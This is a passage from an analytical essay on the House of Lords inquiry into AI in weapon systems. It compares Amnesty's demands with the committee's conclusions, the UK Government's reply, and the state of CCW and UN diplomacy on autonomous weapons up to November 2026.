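Lisvane pointed out that making plutonium takes heavy industry, which other countries can detect, while someone could build an autonomous weapon "in an anonymous shed in some suburb". Taddeo answered that burglaries were common where she came from and the police rarely caught the burglars, but people still locked their doors. She also denied that just anybody could build a weapon to compete with a state's.

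The burglary comparison supports the basic point that a law can be worth having even when many offenders escape. Her factual claim looks weaker now. A state built the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but computing modules like the one reportedly found in its wreckage are on general sale, so controls on exports and components would be less effective than they are for nuclear weapons.

Sarfraz asked whether the UK would fall behind if it overregulated itself while its adversaries "do not play ball". Taddeo replied that countries with no respect for human rights should not set the standard, and that governments could give others incentives to comply. Blanchard said that people need brakes to drive a car well. He saw no military advantage in using a weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians.

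That last claim is too strong. Armies have laid millions of mines, which cannot tell soldiers from civilians either, because mines slow an enemy down. The claim also doesn't address the hard case for Amnesty, which is a drone that distinguishes soldiers from civilians very accurately. Under a ban on targeting people, the UK would have to give up even that drone, while a rival outside the treaty could keep one. The Baltic states faced much the same choice over mines. Blanchard's answer about values is a reason to accept the disadvantage, and accepting it may well be right, but the disadvantage would remain.

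Coyle did not speak on either question.

### The major powers

Hamilton told Coyle that new international law would be of little use without China, Russia, the United States and the NATO countries, and asked what evidence she had of any consensus among them. He added that the Lords' 2018 report on AI had already called for such law and that "absolutely nothing has changed" since.

Hamilton was wrong about *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the report of the committee that Clement-Jones had chaired. It criticised the Government for defining autonomous weapons differently from other countries and recommended a definition closer to theirs, but it did not call for a treaty. Clement-Jones was in the room and did not correct him. Hamilton was more accurate about the lack of progress. CCW states had agreed 11 guiding principles in 2019, but these were not binding, and no new law had followed.

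Coyle disputed only the second part. She had discussed the subject at the UN with colleagues from China, the United States and most NATO countries, and reported "a real willingness to work towards regulation". She conceded that some of them had in mind only non-binding guidance, which the United States usually preferred. Her description of American policy was fair at the time, as the United States had launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. But her evidence of support for guidance did not answer Hamilton's question, which was about law.

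### Ten years for the Arms Trade Treaty

Lisvane said the Committee's difficulty was that weapons were developing very quickly while regulation was "glacially slow". Coyle replied that she had worked for "nearly 10 years" as an advocate for the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international sales of conventional arms. She said the UK had not supported the treaty at first, but changed its position after parliamentary committees made recommendations, and then became one of the treaty's leaders. Lisvane replied that the "lambent phrase" in her answer was "nearly 10 years".

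The joke was fair, because states had begun discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. By the time of the hearing, they had spent about as long on the subject as Coyle had spent on the whole Arms Trade Treaty, and they had not started negotiating.

The comparison is still useful because it shows that a blocked treaty can be adopted quickly if its text is already finished, although Coyle did not make this point. The final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, in March 2013, required consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with Russia and China abstaining. Nobody had a finished text on autonomous weapons to take there.

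Coyle said that the United States, Russia and China had all taken part in those negotiations, although they "may not have signed up". China did join the treaty in 2020, after seven years, so the record is better than Coyle implied. Russia never signed. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified the treaty, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

### Russia's veto

Later in the session Coyle said that Russia was blocking consensus at the CCW and that the chair's reports were being "stripped of any content". Hamilton challenged her again. He said he was "still slightly smarting" from her suggestion that he was wrong, and that it now seemed nothing could happen until Russia lifted its veto.

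Coyle said governments could take discussion of a treaty to another forum. She wanted it to go to the UN General Assembly in New York, where all member states have a voice. She also warned that Russia was not the only obstacle, because other reluctant states had been able to let Russia object without revealing their own positions.

Coyle had taken this position before. After the CCW's previous Review Conference failed in December 2021, Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* quoted her urging committed states to lead "an external process" like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Supporters of both treaties had negotiated them among themselves, outside the CCW.

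Coyle was right that the CCW's consensus rule does not bind every forum. Negotiating elsewhere would avoid the veto Hamilton raised, but it would strengthen his point about the major powers. Russia and the United States take part in the CCW and can block a treaty there. They could not block a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but they could refuse to join it. Its effect on them would then depend on whether stigma can influence countries that stay out. The record on mines suggests that it would have some influence in peacetime and much less when a country feels threatened.

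### What happened to Coyle's forecasts

Coyle saw "a growing head of steam" towards new law. She cited a joint statement by about 70 states at the General Assembly in October 2022, and the Belén communiqué, which Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted in Costa Rica in February 2023. She said the UK had been invited to Costa Rica but did not attend. The communiqué called for a binding treaty. The joint statement was broader and weaker, and referred to rules and measures that could include principles and good practice. Coyle acknowledged that the states behind it "came from different positions".

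Coyle expected more regional meetings, and they took place. Caribbean states issued a declaration in September 2023, and governments met in Manila that December and in Freetown and Vienna in April 2024. She also hoped that the group of 70 would go further at the UN. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Similar resolutions passed by 166 to 3 in 2024 and by 164 to 6 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

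Coyle therefore judged the breadth of support well. But the votes committed states to little. They led to a report by the Secretary-General and two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, but not to treaty negotiations. The United States also moved away from Coyle's position, voting for the first two resolutions and, under a new administration, against the third.

The CCW had given its expert group until 2026 to draft the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards treaty talks. This was progress on the question that had troubled Grocott.

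The CCW's next Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. By its mid-point, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Amnesty had counted 68 in 2021. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to open negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Its publisher, Lex International, wants a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the proposal. Its supporters made concessions through Friday night, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced "protocol", the CCW's term for a binding addition to the convention, with the vaguer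 "instrument". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

The final decision was to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the talks will continue until 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen less favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". Lisvane had made a similar point three and a half years earlier.

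Coyle's warning about states hiding behind Russia has proved more accurate than her account of American willingness. Løvold describes Russia and the United States weakening the text together, and ABC News reports that activists blamed both. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, as Coyle urged in 2021. When the conference closed, no group of states had begun negotiating one.

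## What the Committee's report took up and what it left out

The Committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, seven months after Coyle gave evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) reprints all 36 of its numbered conclusions and recommendations. The peers agreed with Amnesty that people must keep control of these weapons, and wanted some kind of international agreement. They did not recommend a ban on weapons that target people, although Coyle had called such a ban the most important point for the UK.

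### Amnesty's demands and the Committee's conclusions

| Amnesty's demand | The Committee's position |
|---|---|
| A legal duty on all states to keep meaningful human control | The UK should build it into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys (24), at every stage from design to deployment (11) |
| A treaty | An "effective international instrument" (25), which might or might not be binding |
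| A ban on systems that nobody can control | A ban on systems that do not comply with IHL (25) |
| A ban on systems that change their own mission-critical parameters | Article 36 reviews for systems that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review (22) |
| A ban on systems that target people | No conclusion |
| Rules that also cover police use | No conclusion |
| Talks at the UN General Assembly | Criticism of the Government for relying on the CCW, but no conclusion naming another forum |

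The Committee used Amnesty's phrase for human control. It argued that human control was needed for accountability, which it said "cannot be transferred to machines". Coyle wanted a treaty requiring every state to maintain this control, but the Committee addressed the duty only to the UK.

Conclusion 10 lists what matters in deciding whether people have enough control: the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long the system operates. The list covers much of what Coyle had found missing from the 2022 policy paper, but as factors to consider, not requirements. The Committee called control "a difficult concept to define" and set no minimum level of it.

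The Committee was further from Coyle on weapons that keep learning after deployment. Moyes shared Coyle's view. In the House of Lords' June transcript, he says that a weapon still learning its target profiles while in operation would "straightforwardly" be incompatible with effective control. The Committee asked the Government to show that it could review such weapons properly, which assumes that some of them could pass.

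In conclusion 19, the Committee seeks an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which Coyle had not discussed. The only autonomous weapons it proposes to prohibit, in conclusion 25, are those that do not comply with IHL. Using a weapon in breach of IHL is already illegal, so the proposal would mainly add agreed criteria for judging which weapons do not comply. The UK had also co-sponsored draft articles in Geneva in March 2023 on preventing weapons that "by their nature" nobody could use lawfully. Apart from speed and leadership, the Committee asked for little here that the Government had not already proposed. A drone that reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians could pass the Committee's test and still fall under the ban Amnesty sought.

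The peers knew about the proposed ban on targeting people. Hamilton had questioned Coyle about it, using Phalanx as an example, and Moyes defended it at length in June. They left it out of the report either because they were not persuaded or because they could not agree. The omission of policing is easier to explain, since nobody on the Committee had asked Coyle about it.

The Committee was also more hopeful than Coyle had been in her one-word answer to Sarfraz. It concluded that AI-enabled weapons could be faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties (conclusion 13). It asked the Government to measure their performance against that of human-operated weapons, including human error (conclusion 14). Heyns's argument for using such machines depends on that comparison. But the Committee found that determining the net effect of autonomous weapons "is difficult", as quoted by Drone Wars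 UK.

### An instrument, but not necessarily a treaty

According to Drone Wars UK, the Committee "took an unequivocal position in support of an international treaty". As evidence it quotes conclusion 25, which uses the word "instrument", not "treaty". According to the House of Lords summary, the outcome of the international debate "could be a legally binding treaty or non-binding measures". The same wording appears in UK Parliament's press notice, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, and Lisvane repeated it when he opened the Lords debate in April 2024, adding that each approach "has its advocates".

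The peers clearly wanted an international agreement but left its legal form open. Drone Wars UK could cite the next part of conclusion 25, that "non-compliant systems should be prohibited", as evidence that they wanted a binding one, because a political declaration cannot prohibit anything in law. But states could use non-binding measures "clarifying" IHL to declare that existing law already rules such weapons out.

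The Committee probably had to avoid a firm call for a treaty, which might have lost it Hamilton's signature and perhaps others. Hamilton signed the report, but he told the Lords in the debate that he was "not as much in support of this as perhaps I should be" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2024). He was certain that "nothing whatever" would happen.

The Committee came closer to Coyle's view on the choice of forum. It found it "surprising" that the Government wanted to confine discussion to the CCW's expert group, since a year of talks there had produced "no substantive results". This criticism was close to Coyle's complaint about empty reports. Drone Wars UK suggests that pressure from the Committee may have helped persuade the Government to support the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. That vote came a month before the Committee's report, so any pressure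 must have come from the inquiry itself. Campaigners were trying to use the inquiry that way, and Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* urged members to question the minister about UK support for action at the General Assembly.

### What "lethal force" leaves out

In Conclusion 5, the Committee asks the Government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". A "fully" autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" and needs no further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions" such as identifying or engaging targets.

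The first definition repeats, almost word for word, the US paper that the UK had supported in Geneva. Article 36 (2023) had objected to the word "lethal" in that paper four months before the Committee reported. The peers had also heard a definition without "lethal" from Georgia Hinds, who gave evidence for the ICRC. She defined an autonomous weapon as one that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention" (UK Parliament transcript), which is close to Coyle's definition.

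The choice of words makes a difference to the three systems that came up on 27 April.

Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under Coyle's definition, though she would regulate it rather than ban it. It is probably "fully" autonomous under the Committee's definition too, because by "lethal" the Committee surely meant force capable of killing, and Phalanx's gun can certainly kill. "Lethal" could also describe what happens to the target, but then the same gun, in the same mode, would change category depending on whether it was shooting down a missile or an aircraft with a pilot aboard.

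Coyle's definition depends on how the target is chosen, so the Kargu-2, a drone that carries explosives, counts as an autonomous weapon when its sensors choose the target but not when a soldier does. The Committee instead defined autonomy by what a weapon "can" do. If the Kargu-2 is able to find and attack targets alone, it is "fully" autonomous even while a soldier is flying it. That definition would spare investigators from having to prove which mode the drone was in, but it would also apply the label to many weapons that armies never use autonomously.

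Coyle's non-lethal swarm falls under her definition whenever software decides whom to immobilise. The Committee's definition of "fully" autonomous requires lethal force, so the swarm cannot meet it even if no human intervenes. The swarm might count as "partially" autonomous, since that definition does not mention lethality, but then a swarm acting alone would rank as less autonomous than a Kargu-2 controlled by a soldier. Conclusion 25 also concerns only "lethal" weapons, so the proposed international instrument would not cover the swarm. Deleting "with lethal force" from the definition of "fully" autonomous and "lethal" from Conclusion 25 would have solved the problem.

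### How much came from Coyle

The main conclusions are hard to trace to Coyle alone. Six weeks after her evidence, Moyes put nearly the same definition and the same two prohibitions to the peers, and Minor had made a similar case in writing. All three belonged to organisations in the Stop Killer Robots coalition, so any credit for the passages on human control belongs to the campaign as much as to her. The campaign's influence is also uncertain, because the Government already accepted some form of human involvement and military witnesses favoured it too.

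The call for a UK definition has several possible sources. The 2018 Lords report had criticised the Government on the same subject. Christian Enemark told the Committee that the UK appeared to be "a bit of an international outlier", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Taddeo had asked for a realistic definition that states could agree on. In the 2024 debate, Browne quoted that request to the minister, along with Taddeo's warning that loose definitions let states build autonomous weapons without calling them that.

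Other parts of the 27 April hearing match the conclusions more closely than Coyle's evidence does. Browne had complained that he could find out nothing about what the Ministry's ethics panel discussed. In conclusion 32, the Committee asks the Ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, and in conclusion 33 it asks for the panel's remit to cover autonomous weapons. Blanchard had said that the US rules required a new review after a "substantial" change to a weapon without defining the word, and the Committee asks for thresholds in conclusion 22. Other witnesses may have raised these points too.

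The report's conclusions leave out two points that only Coyle made that morning, about police use and non-lethal weapons. The wording on lethal force goes against her point about non-lethal weapons.

Coyle may have had some influence before the inquiry began. Clement-Jones's parliamentary group heard her, according to the Big Innovation Centre brief, less than five months before the House set up the Committee at his suggestion. But he had worked on the subject since at least 2018, so the meeting was at most one of several prompts.

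The peers who had argued with Coyle most were content with the report. Hamilton told the Lords in April 2024 that he had feared the Committee would be "somewhat Luddite", but that his fears were "misplaced". He said he had not understood why so many people from Stop Killer Robots "seemed to be put in front of us". Houghton complained of expert witnesses who seemed to make a living by turning "a practical problem of battlefield management" into an ethical one. He thought the Committee had come to see that armed forces in "more civilised societies" already regulate lethal force remarkably well. These are the recollections of two opponents of new law, and Houghton stressed that he was speaking for himself. But both would have been less content with a report that had adopted Amnesty's programme.

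### The Government's reply

The Government rejected the call for a definition outright in its February 2024 reply. It said there was "a strong tendency" in the debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument banning certain systems. It called this a threat to UK defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine, but did not accuse the Committee of wanting such a ban.

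The fear was reasonable, because Coyle's evidence shows that campaigners did want to use a definition in this way. But the Government was refusing to adopt at home wording that it had supported in Geneva. It could have argued that the Geneva paper tied this wording to rules the UK had helped to draft, and that a definition on its own would be easier for others to exploit, but it did not. Its refusal to adopt a definition also does not stop other states from writing one without the UK.

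The Government's better objection in its reply was that the Committee's definitions concern what a system could do, regardless of any controls on it. A system "prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice" might therefore be banned because of its "underlying system potential". This is a fair criticism of the word "can", as the Kargu-2 shows. It applies equally to Coyle's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons "being able to" target people, but not to her definition, which depends on how the weapon operates.

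On the treaty, the Government replied that IHL was already an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" and that the CCW's expert group was the best place for negotiations. It did not address the Committee's surprise at its reliance on that group. The Government had taken the same position on a treaty in November 2021, when a minister told the Lords that the UK and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument" (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

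The Government also argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while ignoring the rules themselves. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that IHL already prohibits the conduct that worried the Committee. A treaty that only restated IHL would barely restrict the UK, which says it complies anyway. The argument does work against a treaty that goes further, such as Amnesty's, which would ban even accurate weapons that target people, but the Committee had not asked for such a treaty.

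The Ministry of Defence's wording on control moved slightly towards Amnesty's. Coyle had objected to "involvement" and asked for "control", and the ministry now promised "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". Lisvane welcomed the commitment, but the second half of the phrase considerably weakens the first. An engineer's design choices would count as involvement, because the Government explained that it happens at "numerous points" in a system's life, wherever qualified people "influence, direct or limit" its behaviour, and that people other than the weapon's users make some of those decisions.

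The reply gives one useful example of what context means. A fight at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". Coyle had accepted much the same reasoning when she corrected herself about Phalanx, and Taddeo had applied it to submarines.

The Government agreed with much of the rest. It accepted the need for operator training and said it was considering a licensing scheme. It promised to publish the ethics panel's minutes. It also claimed that the panel's terms already covered autonomous weapons, although the 2022 policy paper had said the panel played no part in policy on them. The Committee had asked for thresholds for weapons reviews, but the Government said only that a new review "would be appropriate" after "material changes" to a system, which is as vague as the American "substantial".

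Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* said the Government's reply merely confirmed a course it had already chosen, and they were right about definitions and new law.

### The 2024 debate and UK policy since

Lisvane gave the Government's reply "two cheers" when the Lords debated it on 19 April 2024. He welcomed six points but regretted that the Government would neither define autonomous weapons nor commit to an international instrument. He thought reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in Gaza made an agreement more urgent. Browne compared making policy without a definition to making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". He said the Government seemed to use NATO's definition of "autonomous", but that it left words such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined.

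Clement-Jones came closest to Coyle's position. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited human rights organisations' case for new law and asked whether the UK would support a binding instrument by 2026. Hamilton returned to Phalanx, recalling that the campaigners had said their proposals did not apply to it. That was Coyle's answer after she corrected her first one. He thought the Navy was probably using Phalanx autonomously against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, protecting sailors' lives.

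The minister, the Earl of Minto, did not change his position. Computer Weekly reports that he ruled out both a definition and a new legal instrument, and said that other nations "may seek to use these new technologies irresponsibly". The UK would continue to take part in the CCW talks.

Labour won the general election that July but did not change the government's policy on a treaty. In November 2024 the Ministry issued its detailed rules on dependable AI, which the previous government had promised for early that year. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much greater use of AI and autonomy, including a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027.

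The UK voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, differing from the United States on the third. It could support the resolutions while opposing a treaty because they did not open negotiations on one. The CCW's decision of November 2026 suits the British position better than Amnesty's because the talks stay in the forum the UK prefers and no state has to accept binding rules at the end of them.
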